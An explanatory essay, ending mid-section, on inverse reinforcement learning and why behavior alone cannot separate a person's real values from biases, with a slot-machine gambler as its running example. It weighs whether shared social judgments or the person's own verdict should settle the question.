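# Using shared social norms to decide which human behaviors reflect real values

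## Why behavior alone does not show what a person values

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behavior, words or other evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Inferring what someone wants from what they do is unreliable. A person who plays slot machines every evening may enjoy it, or may dread it and be unable to stop. A complete log of their play fits both accounts, but a system that is supposed to help them would book them a seat in the first case and help them stay away in the second. Because observation alone can settle so little, one proposal is to decide such cases using the judgments people share about one another, including judgments about which pleasures are genuine.

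The best-developed form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which formally states what a person wants by assigning a number to each outcome or sequence of events. The system then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows quite what to write for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of what people did and searches for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,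 and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

The method suits drivers, who mostly want to reach their destination and know how to get there. It usually assumes that people choose the best option, or try to but make random errors. The slot-machine player may be doing neither. A compulsion biases the player's choices in the same direction every night, and a system that allows only for random error will treat the repetition as evidence of a strong desire.

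### Planners, reward functions and readings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out the problem in general form. In their scheme a person has two parts that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p: the rule, rational or not, by which the person turns what they want into what they do. Every bias, compulsion and lapse of memory goes into p. Give R to p and the result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

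p(R) = π

A reading of a person is a planner and a reward function that together satisfy this equation and so reproduce the observed behavior. One reading of the player is that they love the machines and plan their evenings around them. Another is that they would rather be at home but have a planner that fails whenever a casino is nearby. Two readings tie when behavior cannot distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the best case for the observer, that it already knows π perfectly, including what the player would do in casinos they will never visit. Further observation cannot settle anything this knowledge leaves undecided.

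### Any reward function fits any behavior

The first result is that behavior alone rules out no reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π, namely the rule "do π, whatever the reward function is." The player's behavior is therefore consistent with wanting to make money, wanting to lose it, or caring only about something unrelated to money, given a strange enough planner.

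Nobody believes in such planners, but that disbelief comes from prior assumptions about planners rather than from watching the player. An observer cannot work out how likely the behavior is under a given reward function without first saying how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further premise. They also borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a system does when it knows nothing about the reward function, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

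Armstrong gives a less contrived example in an informal version of the argument on the discussion forum LessWrong. An agent repeatedly presses one button. If an outsider flips a switch, the agent moves to a second button, and another flip sends it back. That is the agent's entire program. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch acts on it like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button gives it pleasure. All three readings are coherent, even though the observer has nothing left to learn about the agent.

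### Simplicity does not pick out the right reading

Scientists often find that several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and they construct three absurd readings of a person's behavior that are very short by this measure.

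In one of these planner-reward pairs, the planner ignores its input and outputs π, and the reward function is zero everywhere, so the player wants nothing. In another, the reward function gives 1 to whatever action the player takes and 0 to all others, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This player is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do on each pull. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives a player who wants to do anything except what they do and always chooses wrongly.

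None of these three readings can be much longer than the shortest possible reading. Suppose (p, R) is that shortest reading. Running p on R yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each therefore has a complexity of at most K(p, R) + c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of those extra lines, which stays the same however complicated the person is. The argument assumes a programming language in which the extra code is short. Someone could design a language in which the correct reading has the one-character name "0", but they would have to know the correct reading already. Counting running time as well as length does not help much either, because the reading on which the player wants nothing runs about as fast as π.

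The sign reversal does more damage when it starts from the right answer. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then hand it the reversed reward function, and the minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose the player really loves their children, likes to sleep and pay the rent, and hates the slot machines, with a planner that works well except in the evenings. The reversed reading, with reward function −R, describes someone who hates their children, sleep and solvency and loves the machines. This person packs lunches and pays bills by mistake all day, and gets what they want only in the evenings. Both readings predict the same behavior. Their descriptions differ in length by a couple of minus signs, and which one is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command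 for maximizing or for minimizing. But a value learner keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so a capable system that kept −R would work toward the outcome the person considers worst.

The fully rational reading is the only one of the absurd readings that people sometimes adopt. It is appealing because the rational planner takes only a few lines to write, and no behavior can refute it, since any oddity can be added to the reward function as another taste. But explaining every oddity as a taste leaves no room for mistakes. A chess player who blunders the queen must have wanted to lose it. A gambler who cuts up a bank card in the morning and borrows cash at night must have wanted to do both, in that order. Rawat and Rust remark that if a chess program beats every human, then humans are evidently not perfect optimizers, but the fully rational reading can explain even this by assuming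 that we all like to lose. A system that adopted this reading could only help the slot-machine player repeat the previous evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd readings are close to the minimum length, and that the reversed reading is about as short as the original. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a reasonable reading is much longer than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing out how much it has to contain. For example, in an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable reading must get the size of every such bias right and also identify it as a bias. People disagree about what counts as a bias, and several thousand years of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe for deciding.

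Critics have answered that this argument would prove too much. One could describe the universe with an empty initial state and a single law, "and then everything that happened happened," yet physicists do rather well by looking for simple laws. A reading can also be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, so its complexity alone does not rule it out. This criticism of the conjecture is fair, but it does not affect the reversed reading, which is about as long as the right one whether or not the right one is the shortest.

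A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that one everyday observation should be enough to rule out both the reversed reading and the one on which people want nothing. That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude, and that doing so takes at most one bit of information. But he replied that there are a great many bad readings, and that anyone who keeps excluding them by hand ends up writing in the correct reward function by hand. The observation also excludes these two readings only if we assume that someone who makes a sandwich did not want to be stabbed, an assumption that is obviously true but is not in the data.

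### The chocolate auction

Armstrong gives a toy example of behavior that fits more than one account of what a person values equally well. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it makes sense to bid one's true valuation. The bidder prefers either milk or dark chocolate, and values the preferred kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before saying which kind is for sale, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. The bid goes up by €10 after a 60 and down by €10 after a 0.

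The obvious explanation is anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate. But a perfectly rational bidder would make exactly the same bids if they got €10 worth of satisfaction from naming prices near a number they had just heard. The announcer also habitually describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark as "sour." If "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" subtracts €10, an anchored bidder who prefers dark chocolate will also make the same bids.

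| Number and chocolate announced | Anchored, prefers milk | Rational, prefers milk, enjoys matching the number | Anchored and susceptible to the words, prefers dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, milk | 40 + 10 = €50 | 40 + 10 = €50 | 30 + 10 + 10 = €50 |
| 0, milk | 40 − 10 = €30 | 40 − 10 = €30 | 30 + 10 − 10 = €30 |
| 60, dark | 30 + 10 = €40 | 30 + 10 = €40 | 40 − 10 + 10 = €40 |
| 0, dark | 30 − 10 = €20 | 30 − 10 = €20 | 40 − 10 − 10 = €20 |

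A helper who used the bids to choose a present for this person might well buy the wrong chocolate. The bids have six possible readings, including those in which the bidder really does enjoy a chocolate more when it has a nicer description. The bids provide none of the roughly 2.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 6) needed to choose among these readings.

Another experiment could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should choose 0, so that they can match it with a low bid, while someone who knows about their own anchoring should choose the figure they already meant to bid. Suppose the bidder does the second. We can still explain the choice as rational if we add another preference, for stating one's own valuation when asked. This addition seems ad hoc to people who already assume that bidders care about money and not about random numbers.

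Looking inside a person's head may help, but it does not settle what they value either. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, believe from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers, and call so that he wins big and feels flattered. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variable called "cards" really stands for the cards, and nobody has labeled the variables in a brain.

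### The milder problem of many rewards for one planner

Inverse reinforcement learning has a better-known ambiguity, which arises even when there is no doubt about the planner. Suppose that a person plans rationally, apart from a fixed and known amount of randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates a classical theorem: two reward functions then produce the same behavior if and only if they differ by a term of the form

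Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ the next one, E the average over what might happen next, β the weight the person puts on the next period relative to this one, and Φ any rule that assigns a number to each situation. The term counts each situation's number once when the person enters it and again, with the opposite sign, when they leave. Once weighted by β, these amounts cancel over a whole lifetime, except for an amount that depends on where the person started, which no choice can change.

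An economist can resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, as in a classic model of bus maintenance that specifies the cost of a new engine. Another way is to observe the same person in two environments that work differently enough, which Rawat and Rust report determines the reward function up to a constant. Neither method shows whether the slot-machine player acts from enjoyment or compulsion, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the player does in every environment and still can't tell. Even for a rational planner, the first method relies on the fixed reward being correct. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong one can fit behavior perfectly and still give wrong rewards. They also mention a trivial reward function that always fits, the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action, which closely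 resembles the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the player does.

People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to what they can have right now. This bias is very common and plausibly describes at least some gamblers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, even when the exact bias is known, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot learn enough about such a person's reward function to identify the policy that would serve it best.

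There is some evidence, however, that behavior alone can distinguish a bias from a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention who loses points for hitting cones and parked cars. The researchers tried to explain the driving without the attention limit, by adding an adjustable extra reward and tuning the driver's randomness and patience, and could not reproduce it. But they had chosen in advance to consider only a small family of possible preferences. An unrestricted reward function could have reproduced the driving turn by turn.

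### Normative assumptions

Breaking such a tie requires a normative assumption, which does not come from observation and favors one reading over others that fit the behavior equally well. It may be a judgment about which planners are likely, a stipulation that people are rational, or an instruction about what to look for in the brain. It can be short even when the reward function it singles out is very long. For a computer program with the right layout, the instruction "Find the component that turns histories into numbers, and check that another component chooses actions by consulting it" would be enough. People do not have that layout, so they will need a more elaborate assumption.

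A value learner that outputs a single answer relies on an assumption of this kind, whether or not its designers noticed. In some systems, the assumption is built into the optimization software. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that a reward function with the same value everywhere is consistent with any demonstrations, and that a solver may or may not return it depending on its objective or its rule for ties. In other systems, designers set the assumption as a number. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods require them to specify a "rationality coefficient," which represents how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. In experiments on small grid worlds, setting this coefficient slightly too low seemed to do less harm than setting it too high.

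*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator departs from the learner's model, the resulting error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. In that model, someone who chooses twice as consistently as the learner expects is indistinguishable from someone who wants everything twice as much. The learner therefore could not tell whether a person who plays the same slot machine every night has a rigid habit or a passion for it.

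*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes relying less on guesses about the planner by collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is already known and learning from those examples how people's actions relate to their aims. This is sensible and may be enough for many tasks. But it requires someone to label the reward in the training examples, and it requires people to make the same kinds of mistakes on new tasks as they made on the old ones. The reward is easy to label for a maze or a delivery route, but labeling it for an evening at the slot machines requires already knowing what the gambler values, which is what the method is meant to infer.

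The theorems apply to any observer, so people face the same limit as machines. Yet people distinguish what others want from their lapses every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that came from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. Those shared judgments are one candidate for the assumption a machine should use. Another is the player's own regret, or wish not to want to gamble.

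## The case for letting shared judgments break the tie

People who watched the slot-machine player for a few weeks might notice that the player never smiles, or snaps at a friend who suggests going home, and decide that the player isn't having a good time. The norm tie-breaker is the proposal to use such opinions, where a community shares them, as the normative assumption. When two interpretations fit the behavior equally well, the system keeps the one that the people around the player would find natural.

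This approach needs people's judgments about whether a pleasure or an act reflects what another person really values. These genuineness judgments differ from acceptability ratings, in which people judge whether an act is appropriate or right. For example, someone can believe that gambling is a sin and still see that their uncle loves it.

The main attraction of the proposal is that it rules out many interpretations of behavior at once. No onlooker thinks that a parent who packs lunches every morning hates their children and packs the lunches by mistake. A system that defers to onlookers therefore rejects the interpretation that people want the opposite of what their behavior suggests, and the interpretation that they want nothing, without anybody having to list either one. That leaves cases like the slot machine, where onlookers might hesitate.

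### One person's model of another

Armstrong states the assumption in *Humans interpreting humans* that if H and K are both human, then H's model of K's preferences and rationality is informative about K's actual preferences and rationality. This claim is weak, since a model can be informative and still be wrong quite often.

The examples are deliberately ordinary. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, they are probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Most people accept both statements, usually including the angry person and, once sober, the drunk one. Yet neither statement follows from behavior alone. An observer with no assumptions about people could conclude that alcohol gives them new desires, and that a drunk person who loses their phone wanted to lose it. We conclude instead that their desires stay the same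 and they get worse at planning.

Armstrong's explanation is that people use similar mental machinery to work out what others want, and that they use much the same machinery on themselves. It was easier for natural selection to reuse one faculty than to produce two. Write E for this faculty, with a subscript for its owner. Let h be K's behavior as other people see it, and i the same history as K knows it from the inside, deliberations included. Then for two onlookers, H and J,

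E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(i)

The first ≈ means that the onlookers reach similar verdicts about K. The second means that their verdicts resemble the one K reaches with privileged access to K's own thoughts. If both hold, we can learn roughly how someone understands themselves by watching them, without scanning their brain. Armstrong adds that people have a second faculty, which uses the output of E to predict what K will do next. The two faculties evolved together, so the predictions tend to be accurate, and this makes it feel as though we see directly what other people want.

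However, the chain only shows what K believes about themselves. Inferring K's values from that belief requires assuming that K's self-understanding is roughly accurate, and players often say they can stop whenever they like when they can't.

The assumption also applies only to humans. Armstrong imagines an agent who watches a film scene and then says what they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scene, a character spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In another, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it has nuts. In both cases the agent offers £1 or £3, depending on what the scene contained. Suppose one component of the agent describes the situation and another sets the price. In a human-like agent, the description includes the nuts but not the wheel, yet the wheel still affects the price. We would say that this agent has a preference about nuts and a bias about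 numbers. A second agent could behave identically but have a description that includes the wheel and not the nuts. Armstrong is willing to say that this agent cares about the wheel and has an irrational bias about nuts, but would not call it human. Because the two agents behave identically, a human onlooker would judge both as we judged the first, and would be wrong about the second.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people resemble one another in the way the argument requires. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 participants) or an evaluation by their peers (88 participants). The students predicted more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. Both the students and independent judges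 believed that information about the event led to more accurate predictions. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy from knowing another student's reaction at 30 to 60 percent.

These students were using another person's report of that person's own feelings. A genuineness judgment is an opinion about someone else's feelings, and the experiments did not test such opinions. If anything, they suggest that someone who used to play every evening is a better source on the slot-machine player than a bartender who watches.

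Readers of Armstrong's posts have questioned how well onlookers can judge what a person values. One remarked that people overestimate their ability to guess what others want, and that "he just wants money" is often blatantly wrong. Armstrong agreed, but replied that people still agree with each other far more than random agents would. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* asked what anger would mean to an observer who was not human. The shouting might be a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, or theater. People can agree that someone is "angry" without noticing how much each of them fills in from the context.

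### Why a random number is a bias and an insult is a reason

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong examines how people judge which behaviors reflect wants and which are mistakes, and writes that "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter." Logically, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But people don't think it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because they agree that the time of day matters to what one eats. Inconsistency counts as irrational only when the two situations are the same in every way that matters, and logic does not determine which ways those are.

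Suppose people in a quiet university room hear a random number, and it changes what they offer for a product. Almost everyone calls this a bias. Now suppose the seller insults or compliments them instead, and their offers change by the same amount. Finally, suppose the seller does this while the exchange is broadcast live to the world. Armstrong would call the change in the last case perfectly rational and place the private insult somewhere between bias and rationality. This is a thought experiment, and Armstrong only bets that people would pay more after a compliment. But the classification is hard to dispute, because paying less to someone who has humiliated you in public is a way of standing up for yourself.

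Armstrong traces the difference to the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories a person has a few large, complicated emotions, such as shame or joy, rather than many small preferences. People see a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion, which a person could lose and still be the same person. A random number heard in a calm room involves none of the large emotions, so people judge its effect to be a mistake, whereas an insult involves pride, which everyone recognizes, so they take its effect to reflect a real value.

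A commenter on the post applied the same thought to money pumps, which economists and philosophers use to demonstrate irrationality. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with the goods they started with and less money. But the person might enjoy making the trades, so losing money this way doesn't prove they are irrational. Similarly, if you didn't know that people enjoy coffee, you might think a customer who buys a cup every morning is being exploited, since by noon they have less money and no coffee. A slot machine is close to a literal money pump, and whether it exploits players or sells them entertainment depends on whether the thrill is the sort of thing people care about.

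On this account, people agree because they share a rough list of human motives, which makes the tie-breaker more plausible. The account also exposes a weakness, since a taste that matters enormously to one person but fits no familiar story will look like a compulsion to everyone else. Armstrong admits that the stories are vague and inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

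### Judgments that enter unnoticed

Shared judgments already shape systems whose designers never decided to consult them. Armstrong's example is a programmer who builds a clickbait detector by collecting samples of clickbait, training a neural network on them, and adjusting the settings until the classifications look decent. Each time the programmer adds an article to the collection, they judge that people will click on it and that it is not what people really want to read, even though the work feels like ordinary engineering. They make the same judgment again when they decide that the results look right.

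The second half of that judgment is a genuineness judgment, and the reader who clicks is like the slot-machine player on a smaller scale. The data contain only clicks, so the programmers must supply this judgment themselves. Armstrong does not object to the method, because programmers and readers probably agree about most headlines. He advises programmers to recognize that they are making this judgment, check whether they have strayed into a subject on which people disagree, and expect the detector to do worse on unfamiliar material.

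*Humans interpreting humans* makes a similar point about researchers who model human choices. They can adjust many variables, scenarios and settings until the simulated agent seems human. Armstrong accepts this as long as they admit that they are projecting their own ideas of human rationality onto the agent. This is perhaps the best practical argument for letting shared norms break the tie. If somebody's judgments will enter the system anyway, it is better to collect them openly from many people than to absorb them by accident from whoever was debugging it.

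Collecting them openly is hard because people lie about what they value and are often wrong about themselves. A system trained on a great many of their statements would learn from these lies and errors too. Adding a database in which other people have labeled the lies would make the system rely on the labelers' honesty and self-knowledge instead. *Normative assumptions* suggests that designers first decide which emotions and personal narratives matter, and train the system to recognize them about as well as people do. The system then studies what people say and asks its own questions, using those categories to interpret the answers. Armstrong concedes that this still depends on humans answering questions, but thinks it is more stable than letting a system invent its own categories.

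In the *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others, before it can infer what people want from what they do. People have this ability by instinct and cannot spell it out, so he expected it to be very hard to build into a machine and thought designers would have to do so deliberately. A reader objected that recognizing cats is also instinctive and hard to spell out, yet general learning methods do it better than programs written specifically for that task. Armstrong conceded that the same methods might work for theory of mind if they had the right data.

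Later work supports using shared judgments to interpret behavior. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about which restaurants an agent prefers and estimates how likely each of the agent's moves would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then uses these estimates to calculate how probable each hypothesis is, given the observed moves. The language model had already learned from human writing what a hungry person does when a favorite restaurant is closed, so nobody had to write it down for the system.

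However, a machine that can predict human verdicts may not adopt them. It could predict exactly what the neighbors would say about the slot-machine player and still treat every evening of play as proof that the player wants to gamble. Breaking the tie therefore requires an instruction to use the verdicts.

### Clues or definitions

Shared judgments could be "informative" in two ways. On the evidential version of the proposal, there is a fact about whether the player really values playing, and other people's judgments are evidence of it, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence of whether a bone is broken. On the constitutive version, no such fact exists apart from the human practice of attributing wants to people, so shared judgments help define what the player's values are, as shared usage helps define what a word means.

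Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, defends a view close to the constitutive one. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting a chess program but not a planet. Armstrong describes a broader "preference stance," which allows the agent to be irrational and which we adopt to find out what someone wants so that we can give it to them. The theorems about planners and reward functions imply that a stance can be excellent for prediction but useless for this purpose.

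According to Armstrong, "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation that feels like a fact because we all make it by instinct. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder to people because they can already recognize anger, but for anything without that ability it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. A superintelligent machine that predicted human behavior perfectly could likewise conclude, without making a mistake, that people are fully rational.

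Several readers replied that values are more real than that. One compared them to the files on a hard disk. Somebody who simulated a computer particle by particle would never need the idea of a file, and by Armstrong's reasoning could "prove" that the computer has none. Yet nobody thinks files are a matter of interpretation. We define them roughly as what you see when you open the file viewer, and that is good enough in practice. The commenter proposed a similarly rough definition of values, as the things a person's behavior serves better than most of the alternatives open to them would.

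This reply works well against the reversed reading but helps much less with the slot-machine player. Both readings of the player satisfy the definition, because even a person who dreads the machines does better by playing than by doing most of what a human body could do in an evening, such as walking into traffic. Files also come with a viewer that engineers built. If the nearest thing to a viewer for human values is other people's judgment, then values are whatever that judgment shows, and the comparison supports the constitutive version of the tie-breaker.

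Veedrac, the reader whose comment had prompted *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, used temperature instead. The numbers we use for temperature could rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. On this view, the theorems show only that we can choose how to write preferences down. Veedrac preferred a happy life to one of pure agony, and held that anybody who denied this would be factually wrong. As for Thor, his anger becomes the reasonable explanation once you have seen him in the sky throwing lightning.

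Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. This did not trouble him, because people can define their preferences "to some extent" with their own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then argued that an observer who fully understood conscious experience would have to recognize that people like some things and dislike others.

Veedrac seems to have the stronger argument about agony. If suffering feels bad, anyone who interprets people as seeking it out is wrong about something real. But the player may feel a thrill when the reels spin and dread on the drive to the casino. Even if both feelings are real, an observer who understood them perfectly would still have to decide which one shows what the player values.

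The two versions lead to the same advice unless a whole community makes the same mistake. Suppose a player enjoys a slot machine in a town where everybody believes that nobody could. On the evidential version, the town is wrong, and a well-designed system would look for signs of the error. On a strict constitutive version, the town's judgment determines what the player values, so the player does not value playing. Few people would accept this, and Armstrong's position is milder because it defines values partly by the player's self-reflection. A commenter on the *Ultra-simplified research agenda* suggested another way to soften the strict version, which is to work out what a person wants according to several theories of mind and rely on the conclusions they all share.

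### What a verdict does to the odds

The evidential version has the advantage that one can calculate with it. Suppose that a system begins by thinking it equally likely that the slot-machine player enjoys the machines and that the player is acting from compulsion. Both readings predict the same behavior, so watching the player leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now an observer gives a verdict of "not genuine." Suppose that observers say this in 80 percent of the cases where the pleasure is not genuine and in 20 percent of the cases where it is. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these two figures:

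new odds = old odds × 0.80 / 0.20 = 1 × 4

The odds are now 4 to 1 that the pleasure is not genuine, a probability of 80 percent, so even a single opinion is useful evidence. But if a system kept players away from casinos because of one such opinion, about one in five of those players would be someone who genuinely enjoys gambling.

To measure the 80 and the 20, a researcher would need players whose true values were already known, and behavior cannot reveal those values. The normative assumption is therefore built into the figures. A designer needs to assume only that observers do better than chance, because any ratio above 1 moves the odds in the right direction.

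Casinos and pubs provide a rough real-world counterpart, since several jurisdictions expect venue staff to notice customers with gambling problems. The usual measure of these problems is a questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It doesn't measure whether a pleasure is genuine, but researchers can use it to check the staff's judgments. *Much Ado About Nothing?* (Riley, Lawn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 49 articles on the role of venue staff. In one Australian study, staff identified only 36 percent of the patrons who had problems, and also picked out some who were at no risk.

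How informative such a verdict is depends heavily on how often staff raise false alarms. If they wrongly pick out 9 percent of the other patrons, their suspicion multiplies the odds by 4, as in the example, but at 36 percent it doesn't change the odds at all. A lack of suspicion is weak evidence in any case. Even if staff never raised a false alarm, their failure to notice a patron would only move even odds to 0.64 to 1.

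Some behaviors do help staff recognize problem gamblers. *Validation study of in-venue problem gambler indicators* (Thomas, Delfabbro and Armstrong, 2014; this is Andrew Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the theorems) describes an earlier survey of almost 700 regular gamblers. Of the problem gamblers, 58 percent said they had cried after losing a lot of money, against 5 percent of the others, a ratio of 11.6. Asking the venue for a loan had a ratio of 16. Gambling every day of the week, the one thing we know about our player, had a ratio of only 2.4. But staff seldom see the most telling signs, because they spend around 15 percent of their time near the machines and a customer may cry when no one is watching.

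Crying is also behavior, and it counts as evidence against enjoyment only because we assume that people who cry after losing money are unhappy about it. The tie-breaker relies on the community's assumptions of this kind.

### Why a crowd may count as one witness

If one verdict moves the odds to 4 to 1, agreement from more people can move them further. The odds multiply only if the observers make their mistakes independently, so that one person's error makes another's no more likely. In that case, two observers who agree would give 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and five would give 1,024 to 1.

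In the gambling survey, signs that overlap add less evidence together than they would if they were independent. About a fifth of the gamblers had problems, so the odds that any one of them did start at 1 to 4. Feeling nervous or edgy while gambling has a likelihood ratio of 4.4, which raises the probability to about 53 percent. If crying after a loss were independent of being nervous, its ratio of 11.6 would raise this to about 93 percent. The statistical model that Thomas and colleagues report gives 81 percent, because people who are nervous while gambling are also more likely to cry. Three further signs raise the figure only to 89 percent.

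Observers' judgments can overlap far more than this. In the town where everybody believes that nobody could enjoy a slot machine, residents say "not genuine" whether or not the pleasure is genuine. Each verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million of them don't change the odds that the pleasure is genuine.

Most prejudices are less complete. Suppose that in one case out of ten, something about the player (their age, perhaps, or their clothes) sets off a prejudice that all the observers share, and they all say "not genuine" whatever the truth. In the other nine cases they judge independently, and say "not genuine" seven times in nine when that is right and one time in nine when it is wrong. Each observer still has the same overall record, 80 percent and 20 percent. Here is what unanimous verdicts of "not genuine" do to even odds:

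| Observers who all say "not genuine" | Odds if their errors are independent | Odds if they share the prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1 million to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

When observers may share a prejudice, a second matching opinion strengthens the case a little, but further agreement weakens it. Observers who are right seven times in nine should sometimes disagree, so when twenty of them agree, the most likely explanation is the prejudice. Nine verdicts against one would be much better evidence than ten against none, because the single dissent shows that the prejudice was not at work. Real prejudices are not so all-or-nothing, but a system that only counted votes would still be most confident in unanimous verdicts, where it had the least reason for confidence.

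Venue staff seem to have prejudices of this sort. Riley and colleagues describe research in which staff felt sympathy for older gamblers, whom they saw as pensioners who could not afford to lose, and for women, especially those who cried. They had little sympathy for young men, whom they thought loud, aggressive and able to afford their losses. Yet young men are particularly prone to gambling problems. If a hundred employees all saw young men this way, a system would learn little more from asking all of them than from asking one. It would do better to ask a few people whose prejudices differ, such as a former player, a relative and someone who has never been to a casino. We would need experiments to learn whether observers in general judge the person or only consult their own morals.

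### The limits Armstrong concedes

Armstrong thinks a value learner can't rely on shared judgments everywhere, because the faculty behind them works well only in typical situations. It would start to fail if people could rewrite their own minds or merge with machines. Armstrong uses "typical" broadly, counting the *Star Trek* universe as more typical than seventh-century China because its aliens are modern humans with slight variations, while people in seventh-century China had very unfamiliar ideas about hierarchy and good behavior. Even their minds were similar to ours compared with the full range of possible minds.

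Armstrong thinks that trusting one's gut is mostly sound for people trying to understand one another, but less so for a powerful AI that could transform the world they live in. The *Ultra-simplified research agenda* warns that human preferences may be underdefined in the exotic worlds such systems could produce, and observers can hardly break a tie about a way of life on which nobody has formed a view. When a reader asked how he knew these judgments would generalize badly, Armstrong replied that chess masters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that those programs had not gone on to master other games. This is an analogy rather than evidence, and he welcomed the reader's suggestion to test the claim by experiment.

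Judgments also vary between observers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree as well. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. A judgment about the slot-machine player therefore partly reflects the observer's culture, temperament and the questions they were asked beforehand. A system that changed its observers or reworded its questions could reach opposite conclusions even if the player's behavior stayed the same.

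## The case for leaving the verdict to the person

A system that uses social norms to decide whether a slot-machine player is acting from enjoyment or compulsion has to choose whose norms to consult. The most direct alternative to this tie-breaker is to rely on the player's own judgment. On this view, the player's testimony, regret and considered endorsement should settle the question, whatever anyone else thinks.

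The player knows things that no onlooker does, such as how the drive to the casino feels, and has to live with the result. Autonomy is another reason to leave the verdict to the player. Philosophers usually define it as acting on motives or values that are one's own. Under many theories, called content-neutral, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person arrived at it, not on what it is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, content-neutrality keeps ruling oneself distinct from choosing rightly, and so protects people from paternalistic interference. On such a theory, a player who has thought it over and wants to keep gambling doesn't have to persuade anyone else that it is fun.

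### Taking regret at face value

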